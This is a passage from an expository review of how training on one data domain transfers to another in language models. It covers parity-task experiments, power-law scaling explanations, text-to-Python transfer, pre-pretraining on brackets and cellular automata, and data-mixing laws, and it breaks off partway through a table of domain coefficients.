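With ten domains, the two assumptions give almost the same result, and most experiments could hardly distinguish them. With a thousand, the results are very different. Under the second assumption, foreign data can never bring the data term below 70 per cent, because the model eventually learns everything useful that the foreign data contains. A transfer rate measured with a handful of domains is therefore a poor guide to transfer across a thousand.

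The calculation also assumes that the network has room for every skill. In the quanta model, each skill takes up a certain number of parameters, so a small network can learn only a limited number of skills, whatever its training data contain.

### Skills that build on other skills

Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent of each other, but acknowledged that a hierarchy might be more realistic. A later experiment on such a hierarchy provides some of the best theoretical support for the argument for broad training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used similar strings of 0s and 1s, but with 64 positions that could matter. Each of four basic subtasks was to tell whether the number of 1s in a particular set of four positions was odd or even. A fifth, composite subtask was to do the same for all 16 of those positions together.

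The composite subtask is extremely hard to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64. A network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than chance, so it gets almost no sign of progress. Each basic subtask has only about 635,000 possible sets of positions, and a network that has solved all four can combine their results to get the composite answer.

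The researchers trained 40 networks on the composite subtask alone and 40 on an equal mixture of all five subtasks. After 2 billion samples, none of the networks trained on the composite subtask alone had learned it, while 27 of those trained on the mixture had. Replacing four-fifths of the composite samples with samples from the other four subtasks therefore helped. This means the transfer rate defined earlier was above 1, a condition that looked very demanding in the fixed-budget arithmetic.

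The networks in these runs had two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite subtask from the mixture, and they took much longer. This fits the explanation that the first layer solves the basic subtasks and the second combines the results. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because networks with one hidden layer also gained from the mixture.

Nobody knows how often real domains are related in this way. The researchers describe their task as "fairly contrived", and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. Parity problems are also an extreme case, because a nearly correct solution doesn't lower the loss. In most real subjects a partly correct understanding lowers it a little, so a network can improve step by step on data from its own domain alone. The benefit also depends on which data the mixture contains.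 The four basic subtasks helped because the composite one was built from them, and a fifth on unrelated positions should not help in this way. Dependence between skills is a good reason to expect large gains from particular other domains, such as algebra for a model that is learning physics, but not from all of them.

### Why natural data produce power laws

One influential account of the scaling laws attributes the power law mainly to the data. On this account, natural data contain things to learn at every level of rarity, and a sufficiently general network learns the common ones before the rare ones. The architecture affects how quickly the network learns them, but has less effect on the shape of the curve. This account casts doubt on treating the scaling laws as evidence that networks find deep structure common to all their data, as people sometimes do.

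Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. The words ranked 1,001 to 10,000 therefore make up about as much of a text as those ranked 101 to 1,000, because each is rarer but there are ten times as many of them. Knowledge may well be structured similarly. A subject divides into branches, branches into topics, and topics into details. If each level has twice as many distinctions as the one above, and each distinction matters slightly less than half as often, then each level adds almost as much as the one above. A model can then keep improving for a very long time, though each improvement requires more data than the one before.

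A training set can also get this shape by combining many sources, even if a model would soon learn all it could from any one of them. This works only if each source adds something new to predict. On this account, diverse domains do so because their information mostly doesn't overlap. A chemistry textbook and a collection of love stories both use English grammar, but most of what helps a model predict one is useless for predicting the other.

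This is nearly the opposite of the argument's first step. If the chemistry textbook mostly repeated patterns from the love stories, adding it would give the model little more to learn, and the curve would flatten sooner. Smooth scaling on varied data may therefore depend on how much the domains differ. Transfer is still possible under this account, since domains can overlap a little and still be mostly distinct. The account is also informal, and nobody has derived "largely" from a measurement. But someone who accepts the account can't also cite smooth scaling as evidence for universal transfer.

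*Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* gives a more mathematical account, using percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how connected clusters form. In its model, data consist either of one dominant connected surface with few dimensions or of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The first case corresponds to an older explanation of scaling, in which a network approximates a smooth function ever more finely, and the second to the quanta hypothesis. On a connected surface, an example can help with nearby examples, including those in another domain, but if the clusters are truly separate, examples from one can't help with another. Both cases produce power-law scaling, so this theory also leaves open whether training on one domain helps in others.

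### Predicting the exponent from the text

Until recently, theories of this kind explained why loss might follow some power law but couldn't predict the exponent for a real body of text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim to be the first to predict the data exponent, which they derive from two properties of the text.

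The first is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. A token two places back usually helps predict the next one more than a token fifty places back does. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this correlation falls roughly as n^−β with distance n. A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in the training data, and for a dataset of P tokens that noise shrinks as 1/√P. The distance over which the model can use earlier tokens therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).

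The second property is how much those earlier tokens help predict the next one. As the model uses more of them, the next token's unpredictability falls toward a floor, and the remaining gap shrinks as n^−γ. Together, these two properties suggest that the reducible loss should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | β | γ | Predicted data exponent | Reducible loss left after ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
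| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 65% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 72% |

The researchers then trained small language models from scratch on each text, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The prediction isn't fully independent of the training runs, because the team couldn't feasibly count every possible context and so estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Even with the most data, the models could use only a few tens of earlier tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

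Like the Chinchilla law, the formula describes how a model improves with extra data but doesn't address transfer. It uses the statistics of one body of text to predict how quickly a model will learn that text. The two exponents differ, so extra data improves a model at different rates for stories and encyclopedia articles, even when the model is trained and tested on the same kind of text.

The derivation also lends some weight to the objection that power laws are shallow, because it uses only the correlations between pairs of tokens and the average unpredictability of the next one. Neither requires anything like understanding, so data with the right correlations but no meaning could produce a similar curve. Even a long series of flips of a biased coin, occasionally swapped for one with a different bias, can appear to have structure at many scales, although a learner needs only one number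 for each coin, its bias. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data had no explicit power-law structure.

The loss can also follow a power law without the network learning a representation. Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully derived a scaling law for a model whose internal features are random. This model never discovers a shared pattern, so the second step of the argument is false for it, but its loss still follows a power law.

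The steepness of the curve may be more informative than its shape. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features, which would need far more data to make use of long contexts. If so, the exponents that real language models achieve are evidence that they learn useful features from text. This supports the part of the second step about learning patterns, but doesn't settle whether a model reuses in tax law what it learned from Python, which is the other part.

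## How much data from one domain is worth in another

The most direct way to test whether a model reuses what it learned in one domain is to train it on that domain and measure how well it does in another. Researchers have tried this with English and Python, with pairs of human languages, and with data that contain no language, such as sequences of brackets. In most of these experiments, the model trains on the other domain first and the target domain second, so the results show how much earlier training helps later learning. They may not apply to models that learn all their domains together.

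### English before Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. At OpenAI, they trained some models on Python alone. Others first learned from 24 billion characters of text from web pages, Wikipedia and books, and then trained on Python until they stopped improving. Model sizes and Python datasets each covered four orders of magnitude. For each pretrained model, the team worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. Where Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

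D_T = k(D_F)^α(N)^β

D_T is that extra Python, measured in characters, and the team calls it the effective data transferred. D_F is the amount of Python the model actually trained on, and N is its number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters, N^β is about 774, and multiplying by k gives 14.7 million. With 300,000 characters of Python, (D_F)^α is about 9.7, so D_T is about 142 million characters, or 475 times the Python in the training set. The paper's caption for this example gives a figure of about 1,000 times, read off the measured curves. A formula that covers so many sizes can easily be off by a factor of two at a single point. The table continues the calculation for larger Python datasets.

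| Characters of Python | Extra effective Python from text | Extra per character of real Python |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |
| 300 million | 494 million | 1.6 |

The last row assumes that the formula still holds with that much Python, which it may not. The team fitted it only to models trained on at most a tenth of the Python they would need to get within about 1 per cent of their best possible loss.

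The 475-fold gain took 24 billion characters of text to produce. Dividing 142 million by 24 billion gives a transfer rate of about 0.006, or about 0.013 with the caption's figure, so each character of text was worth roughly a hundredth of a character of Python. The multiplier was large because there were only 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. The rate is an average over all the text, so it doesn't show how much the last billion characters contributed.

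The formula conflicts with the effective-data model, which assumes a constant transfer rate. As the Python dataset grows a thousandfold, the value of the same English text rises from 142 million characters of Python to 494 million. A model trained on more Python can apparently make more use of what it learned from English, even though the English contributes less relative to the Python itself. Larger models also benefit more from the same text, since ten times the parameters multiplies D_T by about 2.4.

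Data from a closer domain was worth more. When the team replaced half of the text with code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed the same. For the 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python, D_T became almost four times as large. The team estimated an elevenfold increase for a model the size of GPT-3 with almost no Python, but this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they trained. They had expected a larger gain from such similar data, and concluded that it is best to train entirely on the domain of interest where possible.

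Some of this apparent transfer could have come from Python in the web text. Before fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3 per cent of their text. The team tested this explanation by adding 0.3 per cent Python to the text. If the Python already there had accounted for the whole effect, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the effect was probably real transfer. Python files also contain English in comments and function names, so part of what transferred may simply have been English.

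### When home data are plentiful

Some models did worse with pretraining than when trained from scratch, including those with 1 million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the amount of Python at which more data had almost stopped helping. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", because the weights seem to become fixed during pretraining and then adapt poorly. D_T and the transfer rate are both negative in these cases. The team did not search for training settings that might have prevented ossification, and they note that large models may behave differently.

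Pretraining a much larger model brought little or no benefit, but did no harm, when data from the target domain was plentiful. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in English, French, German or Romanian, or in mixtures of English with one of the others, then fine-tuned it to translate. When they used the full translation datasets, which had 21 billion tokens for English to French, pretraining improved the translations little or not at all.

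With less translation data, the choice of pretraining language mattered a lot. The team scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match a human translation, and with a second metric, COMET. When the model had trained on a mixture of English and French, more pretraining steadily improved its English-to-French translations. When it had trained on only one language, whether English, German or Romanian, the scores improved up to a point and then fluctuated or fell. Yet the loss on the translation task kept improving in all of these cases.

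More German text lowered the loss of a model translating English into French, but beyond some point it made the translations worse. The transfer rate can therefore be positive when measured by loss and negative when measured by the quality of the model's output. Almost all the evidence from scaling laws uses loss, so it could overstate how useful data from another domain is for some tasks.

English-to-German translation, however, improved steadily with every pretraining language the team tried, including French alone and Romanian alone. Isik and colleagues attribute the falling scores on the other task to poor alignment, which they measure by the share of pretraining text in the task's two languages. By that measure, Romanian text is equally unrelated to both tasks, so the measure can't explain why it harmed only one of them.

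### Five targets, including a cat

Python is only one target. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on five: invented biographies from a fantasy world, recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, emails from the company Enron, and the genome of a house cat. Barnett, at Epoch AI, took the model at 15 stages of its pretraining on the Pile and fine-tuned each version on between 10 and 1,100 tokens, which gave 150 runs per dataset. The formula was

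L = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the floor on the loss. With enough pretraining, A·p^−α approaches zero, leaving only G in the brackets, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. G·f^−β is the reducible loss that would remain after unlimited pretraining, so only more data from the target can reduce it. The third column below gives this loss for 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data, the largest amount in the experiment.

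| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap, G | Reducible loss left after unlimited pretraining | Floor, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 2.57 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.54 | 1.37 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.11 | 2.68 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.76 |

The invented biographies had by far the largest gap, although they are in ordinary English. A likely reason is that pretraining can teach a model how biographies usually read, but not who won a war in a world that GPT-3.5 and a simulation program made up for the experiment. The Enron emails barely test transfer, because the Pile already contained them.

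A small transfer gap can mean either that pretraining taught the model nearly everything useful or that there was hardly anything to learn. The gap between English and DNA was small, but Barnett doesn't interpret it as strong transfer. On the other four datasets, the loss fell smoothly as pretraining went on, while on the genome it moved erratically, with no clear benefit from more text. The genome also had the highest loss floor, which suggests that most of it is unpredictable to such a model and that there was little for any training to improve. Barnett points out that a dataset of random digits would probably have a small transfer gap too.

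These results come from one model and very little fine-tuning data, at most about two pages of text. Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps but did not test this.

### How far foreign text can take a model

Fine-tuning always adds some home data, so it can hide how little a model got from elsewhere. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, left it out. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, most of them general mixtures or web text and one of them, StarCoder, entirely code. They then measured how well each model predicted the other datasets. If a model trains on domain 0 and takes its test on domain 1, the two losses follow a curve of this form:

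L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

L₀ − E₀ is the reducible loss in the training domain. E₁|₀ is the loss that would remain in the test domain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data from the training domain. K and κ describe how improvement in the training domain carries over to the test domain. If κ is 1, the improvement in the test domain is proportional to the improvement in the training domain. If κ is above 1, each further improvement of the same size in the training domain brings a smaller one in the test domain.

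For most pairs κ was close to 1, which supports the argument about shared structure. The exceptions were transfers from text with little or no code to pure code, where κ was well above 1. Once models became very good at English, they hardly improved any further at code.

Extended to unlimited training, the curves also leveled off at a loss in the test domain well above what training on that domain could achieve. This was true even for two broadly similar mixtures, SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus. It limits how much foreign data can be worth when used alone. If a model can reach the same final loss with 2 billion tokens of home data, then no amount of foreign data is worth more than 2 billion home tokens. The average transfer rate is therefore at most 0.2 for 10 billion foreign tokens and 0.0002 for 10 trillion. The team says its estimates of these final losses are the most likely source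 of error in the fits.

On multiple-choice tests such as ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, κ tended instead to be below 1, so each further improvement in the training loss brought a larger improvement on the test. The team tentatively suggests that such questions resemble rare parts of the training data, which models learn late. If so, the result partly reflects data from the test's own domain that were already in the training set. It is still evidence against the idea that general progress always helps rare skills less and less.

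### Brackets and cellular automata before language

English and code share words, as do most pairs of European languages, so a stricter test of the claim that any domain helps any other needs data with no such overlap. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) traces tests of this kind back to at least 2020, when Papadimitriou and Jurafsky pretrained networks on music and on artificial grammars before testing them on human language. In the current version, a model first trains briefly on artificial sequences, a stage called pre-pretraining, and then goes through ordinary pretraining.

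Balanced brackets are a common choice of formal language. In a Dyck language, every opening bracket must have a closing partner, as in ( [ ] ). In a shuffled Dyck language, pairs of different types can also interleave, as in ( [ ) ]. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tested training on 30 million to 260 million tokens of formal languages before training on natural language. For three kinds of bracket language, one token replaced more than one token of ordinary text, a transfer rate above 1, even though the data contained no words. Training first on two of these languages also worked better than a similar first stage on natural language.

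Adding more formal-language data (brackets) lowered the later loss on natural language up to a point, then raised it. The results also showed that not every kind of data helps in a first stage of training.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used data that look even less like language. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from the state of its neighbours. The team used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states. The rule for each sequence was a different small neural network with random weights, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones.

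After training models on 164 million automaton tokens, the team trained them on web text, mathematics or code. It compared them with models that had no first stage and with models whose first stage was brackets or ordinary text. For the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters and then trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, the automaton stage lowered the final perplexity by 6 per cent. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and this corresponds to a fall of about 0.06 in the loss. The model trained on automata also reached the final perplexity of the model with no first stage 1.6 times as fast. In a separate comparison on a smaller web dataset, a first stage of 164 million automaton tokens helped more than one of 1.6 billion tokens of text.

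The effects on reasoning tests were less consistent. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent when the model had 32 attempts at each problem. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, it rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent with four attempts. The team found no statistically significant gain on HumanEval, a programming test.

These experiments are small by the standards of commercial models, which often train on tens of trillions of tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the broadest test of scale, with models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. They mostly used shuffled brackets and compared four training mixtures. With 21 billion tokens of pretraining, average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The 7-billion-parameter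 model gained an average of 0.6 points in a longer run.

Control models trained on ordinary text from the training mixture during the same first stage. Their scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.4 points on average, so extra training steps can't explain the gain from brackets. However, most configurations had only one run. On OLMo3, one of the four mixtures, the larger models gained nothing, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

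The choice of artificial data also mattered, even among abstract puzzles that seem much alike to a person. In a task called Set, the model reads a list and must copy it without the duplicates, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. At 3 billion parameters, training first on Set lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points and hurt performance on all four mixtures. Brackets raised the average by 1.3 points and automata by 1.2.

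Other papers have extended the approach to more kinds of data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports gains from simple algorithmic tasks in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but also reports that more such data don't always help. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trains on formal logical derivations, then on 100 billion tokens of text.

### What carries over

Shared content can't explain these gains, because an automaton sequence contains no facts or words, and Lee and colleagues discarded the part of the network that represents tokens before the language stage began. What carried over must have been either a way of processing sequences or just a better set of starting weights.

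Some evidence suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from better starting weights. Researchers can set weights to a suitable size and pattern by hand, without any training, and this usually helps later training. Lee and colleagues tried one such method, mimetic initialisation, and found that training on automata worked better. An advantage that came only from the starting weights might also fade as training went on, but in the runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues the advantage remained after 100 billion tokens.

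Most of the evidence suggests that what transfers between domains is the ability to look back through a sequence. A model must find the opening bracket to close it, the same part of the previous grid to predict a cell, and often a name from several paragraphs earlier to continue a story. The Set task requires the model to know whether a number has already appeared but not where, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this may be why Set failed.

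Their measurements mostly fit this account. Training on brackets improved models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all 12 combinations of model size and mixture, and seven of those improvements were stable from one checkpoint to the next. Only one of the 12 combinations showed a stable gain on a test of grammatical judgement, although earlier work had proposed that models learn something about grammar from brackets because sentences also nest inside one another.

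After the automaton stage, Lee and colleagues reset one kind of component at a time to random values, then continued training on language. Resetting the attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier tokens, removed more of the benefit than resetting anything else. Some attention components match a repeated sequence to its earlier occurrence, which is a step in copying what came next. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many of these in models trained on automata as in untrained models.

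A general ability to look back does not fully explain the transfer. In the longest run by Yamaguchi and colleagues on plain web text, the model with the bracket stage was slightly worse at repeating nouns after 100 billion tokens, yet it scored 1.6 points higher on the benchmarks. *Procedural Pretraining* found that attention layers carried the benefit for pure code, while MLP layers, which process each position separately, carried it for natural language. Lee and colleagues found that web text gained most from complicated, hard-to-compress automata, and code from simpler ones. If only a general ability to look back carried over, the match between the automata and the target should matter less.

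These experiments are good evidence for the argument's second step, that a network can learn a pattern in one place and reuse it in another. They are much weaker evidence for the fourth step, that the total benefit accelerates as domains are added, because a model needs to learn retrieval only once and can also learn it from ordinary text.

### Size, sign and direction

Pre-pretraining can have very high transfer rates. After training on 164 million automaton tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model of Lee and colleagues needed about 61 billion tokens of text to match an ordinary model trained on 98 billion. This saved some 37 billion tokens, so each automaton token was worth about 220 tokens of text. In one comparison by Yamaguchi and colleagues, roughly a billion bracket tokens saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, a rate of at least 20. By contrast, the rate from text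 to Python was about 0.01.

The rates are high partly because the learning curve is so flat by that stage. The saving of 21 billion tokens comes from comparing two benchmark averages, 62.3 for the model with brackets and 62.0 for the one without. When billions of extra tokens barely improve a model, any small gain from another source is worth billions of tokens. The rate also won't hold indefinitely as a developer adds more brackets. It may be far above 1 for the first few hundred million tokens and below zero for the next few hundred million.

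In the translation experiments, French text alone prepared a model for English-to-French translation almost as well as an equal mixture of the two languages, but English text alone did much worse. Isik and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to write in French. If it had to write in English, English text might well be more useful than French.

The same asymmetry appeared in an informal experiment on Babbage and Davinci, two old OpenAI models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 200 examples of one task and then on 10 of another, for every pairing of eight tasks. Training on addition improved subtraction more than the reverse. Training on translation improved performance on a set of questions about faith, but training on those questions either had no effect on translation or made it worse. Babbage, the smaller model, gained more from other tasks than Davinci did, though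 Davinci may have had less room to improve.

The strongest version of the argument, that every domain helps every other, is therefore false for at least some models and amounts of data. The rate was below zero for small models with plenty of Python, models trained on Set before language, and models trained on too many brackets. But positive rates were more common, including some between domains that seem to have nothing in common. When the added data was ordinary text and the target was a substantial domain such as code, the rate was far below 1, so the text could supplement scarce data from the target domain but was a very poor replacement for it.

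## What happens when domains are trained together

Training a model on one domain and then on another shows whether the first helps with the second, but testing for synergy between them requires training models on different mixtures. Most mixture experiments hold the total number of tokens fixed, so adding data from one domain means removing data from another.

### Replacing text with code

Researchers have studied code more than any other domain. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from zero to 100 per cent and filling the rest with ordinary text. Average scores on tests of reasoning in ordinary language were highest with 25 per cent code, 3.4 per cent above the model trained without code. Scores stayed high until code reached 75 per cent, then fell quickly. The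 model trained only on code scored 18.3 per cent below the one trained without it.

The team had 503 billion tokens of text, so the models weren't short of it. Replacing 50 billion tokens of text with code still improved reasoning, so an average token of code helped reasoning more than the text it replaced. If ordinary text counts as the home domain, the transfer rate was above 1. The gain was small, though, and the team trained only one model on each mixture.

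Scores on two sets of general-knowledge questions fell by 3.4 per cent when code made up 25 per cent of the training data, by 31 per cent when it made up 75 per cent, and by 86 per cent when the data was all code. More code left less text in the training data, and therefore fewer facts, so these falls don't show that code interferes with learning facts.

The order of the data mattered as well as the shares. In a longer comparison, each model trained on 400 billion tokens. A model trained on equal parts code and text throughout scored 3.2 per cent higher on reasoning than a text-only model. Another trained on 200 billion tokens of code first, then 200 billion of text with a little code mixed in. It scored 8.8 per cent higher than the text-only model, with about as much code in total as the first. Code in the last stage of training even helped with general knowledge. When the team finished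 training with 40 billion tokens of high-quality data, general-knowledge scores rose by 10.1 per cent if a fifth of those tokens were code, and by 3.1 per cent if none were.

The effect of training on code also depends on the kind of code, which a single transfer rate from code to reasoning would not capture. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training data for a model trained only on web code with synthetic Python problems that had passed formal checks, reasoning scores rose by 9 per cent and programming scores by 44.9 per cent.

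Later work broadly agrees on the best share of code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, puts it at 15 to 25 per cent for reasoning in ordinary language. But the effect of code varies a lot between benchmarks, which an average hides. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine mixtures with 25, 35 or 45 per cent code. More code went with better scores on science questions and questions about social situations, but worse scores on physical reasoning. Even among tests of whether one statement follows from another, the correlation with the share of code ranged from −0.68 to 0.25 in models with 1 billion parameters. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to pass the usual significance test, so most of these correlations could be noise.

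### Predicting loss from the mixture

Training a large model on every possible mixture would cost far too much, so researchers fit formulas to small runs. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that a simple one worked well when the model size and number of tokens stayed fixed:

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(w_i1 r_1 + w_i2 r_2 + …)

L_i is the loss in domain i, and r_1, r_2 and so on are the shares of the training domains. c_i is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, and k_i sets the scale of the rest. Each weight w_ij describes how the share of domain j affects the loss in domain i. If the weight is negative, a larger share lowers the loss.

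This law has no term for pairs of domains, yet it accurately predicted the results of unseen mixtures. For mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages, its average error on code was 0.037, compared with 0.218 for an alternative that multiplied the three shares together. This is only weak evidence against synergy, because the alternative's product is zero whenever one domain is missing, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from one particular pair.

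Ye and colleagues also fitted the law to five broad domains of the Pile. Most of the weights between different domains were close to zero, so the loss in a domain depended mainly on that domain's share of the training data. Among the exceptions, dialogue helped with internet text and symbolic data made the model worse at prose.

Whether a domain counts as helpful, unrelated or harmful in such a fit depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the weights. Because shares always add up to 1, adding 2 to every weight multiplies the exponential by e² for any mixture, and dividing k_i by e² cancels this out. A fit in which code helps and prose has no effect can therefore make exactly the same predictions as one in which code has no effect and prose does harm. So experiments with a fixed budget measure how good one domain is compared with the others, not what it would add to an existing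 dataset.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the shares into the Chinchilla law:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^g₁ + C₂h₂^g₂ + …) + A/N^a + B/D^b

The h's are the training domains' shares of the mixture, and the C's and g's are fitted constants that describe how useful each domain is for the target. The new term doesn't contain N or D, so in this version a poor mixture adds the same amount to the loss however large the model and dataset are. In a second version, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture changes with scale.

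The team fitted the laws to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used the first version of the laws to choose mixtures for models with 7 billion parameters. They trained four of these larger models, each on 150 billion tokens. One mixture minimised the predicted average loss over the training domains, and another minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality examples. The third gave every domain an equal share, and the fourth used the default shares of SlimPajama, the source dataset. CORE is a collection of standard tests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, and ARC-Challenge is a set of harder school science questions.

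| Mixture | CORE | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 | 40 |
| Tuned for the average loss | 56 | 32 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 | 46 | 40 |
| Default shares | 52 | 25 | 51 | 43 |

The model trained on the default mixture did no better than guessing on MMLU, where each question has four options. A model trained on the same number of tokens from the same seven domains, but in different proportions, scored 37. Ye and colleagues found a similar benefit in a 1-billion-parameter model. Training on 100 billion tokens of a tuned mixture gave about the same loss as training on an estimated 148 billion tokens of the default mixture.

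If every token were equally useful for every target, changing each domain's share of the training data would have no effect. Tuning these shares does help, so tokens aren't interchangeable and transfer between domains is far from complete. But tuning would also help if all the transfer rates were positive and unequal, so its benefit doesn't show that any rate is negative.

These laws are useful to developers but not always reliable. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods for choosing a mixture gave inconsistent results because they set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes the failure of small experiments to predict larger ones to differences in how often data repeat. A small run may use a scarce source only once, while a full-size run with the same mixture goes through it many times. The tests also vary widely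 in scale. *RegMix* used 512 models of 1 million parameters each to choose a mixture for a model of 1 billion, while *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports gains in models of up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time.

### Why a fixed budget means some domains lose

Suppose a developer has found the mixture with the lowest average loss across all domains. Any change to the mixture that lowers the loss in one domain, such as code, must raise it in at least one other, because otherwise the change would lower the average, which is already at its minimum.

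*Chameleon* (2025) gives an example from models with 684 million parameters. It compares its own tuned mixture of training data with a published one that Ye and colleagues had tuned for a different dataset. The mixture from Ye and colleagues gave a perplexity (lower is better) that was 9 per cent lower on scientific papers and 5 per cent lower on GitHub code, but 15 per cent higher on books and 10 per cent higher on a general web crawl.

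Such harm needn't involve interference, since the model has also read fewer books. It can arise even when every domain helps every other.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation based on the quanta hypothesis. They assume that domains share their most common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, and differ in their rare ones. A model of limited size can learn only so many skills. When one domain gets a larger share of the training data, its specialised skills come up more often, so the model learns more of them and fewer of those specific to other domains.

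In the simplest version of the theory, the loss in a domain from skills the model hasn't learned is proportional to x^−b, where x is the number of skills it has learned there. Suppose b is 0.3 and a model has room for 1,000 skills, split equally between two domains. If a change in the mixture moves the split to 800 and 200, this part of the loss falls by 13 per cent in the first domain and rises by 32 per cent in the second. The rise is larger than the fall because the skills lost in the second domain are more common than those gained in the first.

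Dai and Zheng's law fitted observed losses better than earlier mixing laws did, with fewer parameters. The law assumes that domains don't share rare skills, but its good fit is only weak evidence for this, because in a test on artificial data its error stayed low even when domains shared up to 40 per cent of those skills.

Their framework also suggests why mixture experiments might miss shared structure. If every domain teaches basic grammar, a model learns it from any mixture, so the shared part of the loss barely changes when the proportions do. Experiments at a fixed budget can therefore find that most domains are "unrelated" even if the domains have a lot in common, as long as every mixture teaches the common part equally well.

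### A data exponent for each mixture

Hamidieh and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure synergy between domains. They compared the results of 52 existing open models on 11 benchmarks, rather than training new models on mixtures they had designed. The models had public training mixtures and ranged from 70 million to 20 billion parameters. The researchers sorted the training sources into eight domains: web pages, books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, science, and question-and-answer sites.

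Their first law changes only the data term of the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + (B/D^b) × (u₁D)^(−γ₁u₁) × (u₂D)^(−γ₂u₂) × …

Here u₁ is the first domain's share of the training data, so u₁D is the number of tokens from that domain. The coefficient γ₁ describes how the domain affects one particular benchmark. As data from the domain increase, the loss on that benchmark falls faster than its baseline rate if γ₁ is positive and more slowly if it's negative. If all the coefficients are zero, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

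For a fixed mixture, the data exponent is b plus the average of the domains' γ values, weighted by each domain's share of the mixture. A domain with a γ of 1 and a 10 per cent share would add 0.1 to the exponent. This is transfer in the sense used here, because each domain has its own effect regardless of which others are present, though Hamidieh and colleagues call it first-order synergy.

The table gives the coefficients for HumanEval (programming), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions).

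| Training domain | HumanEval | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.34 | +0.67 | +0.31 |
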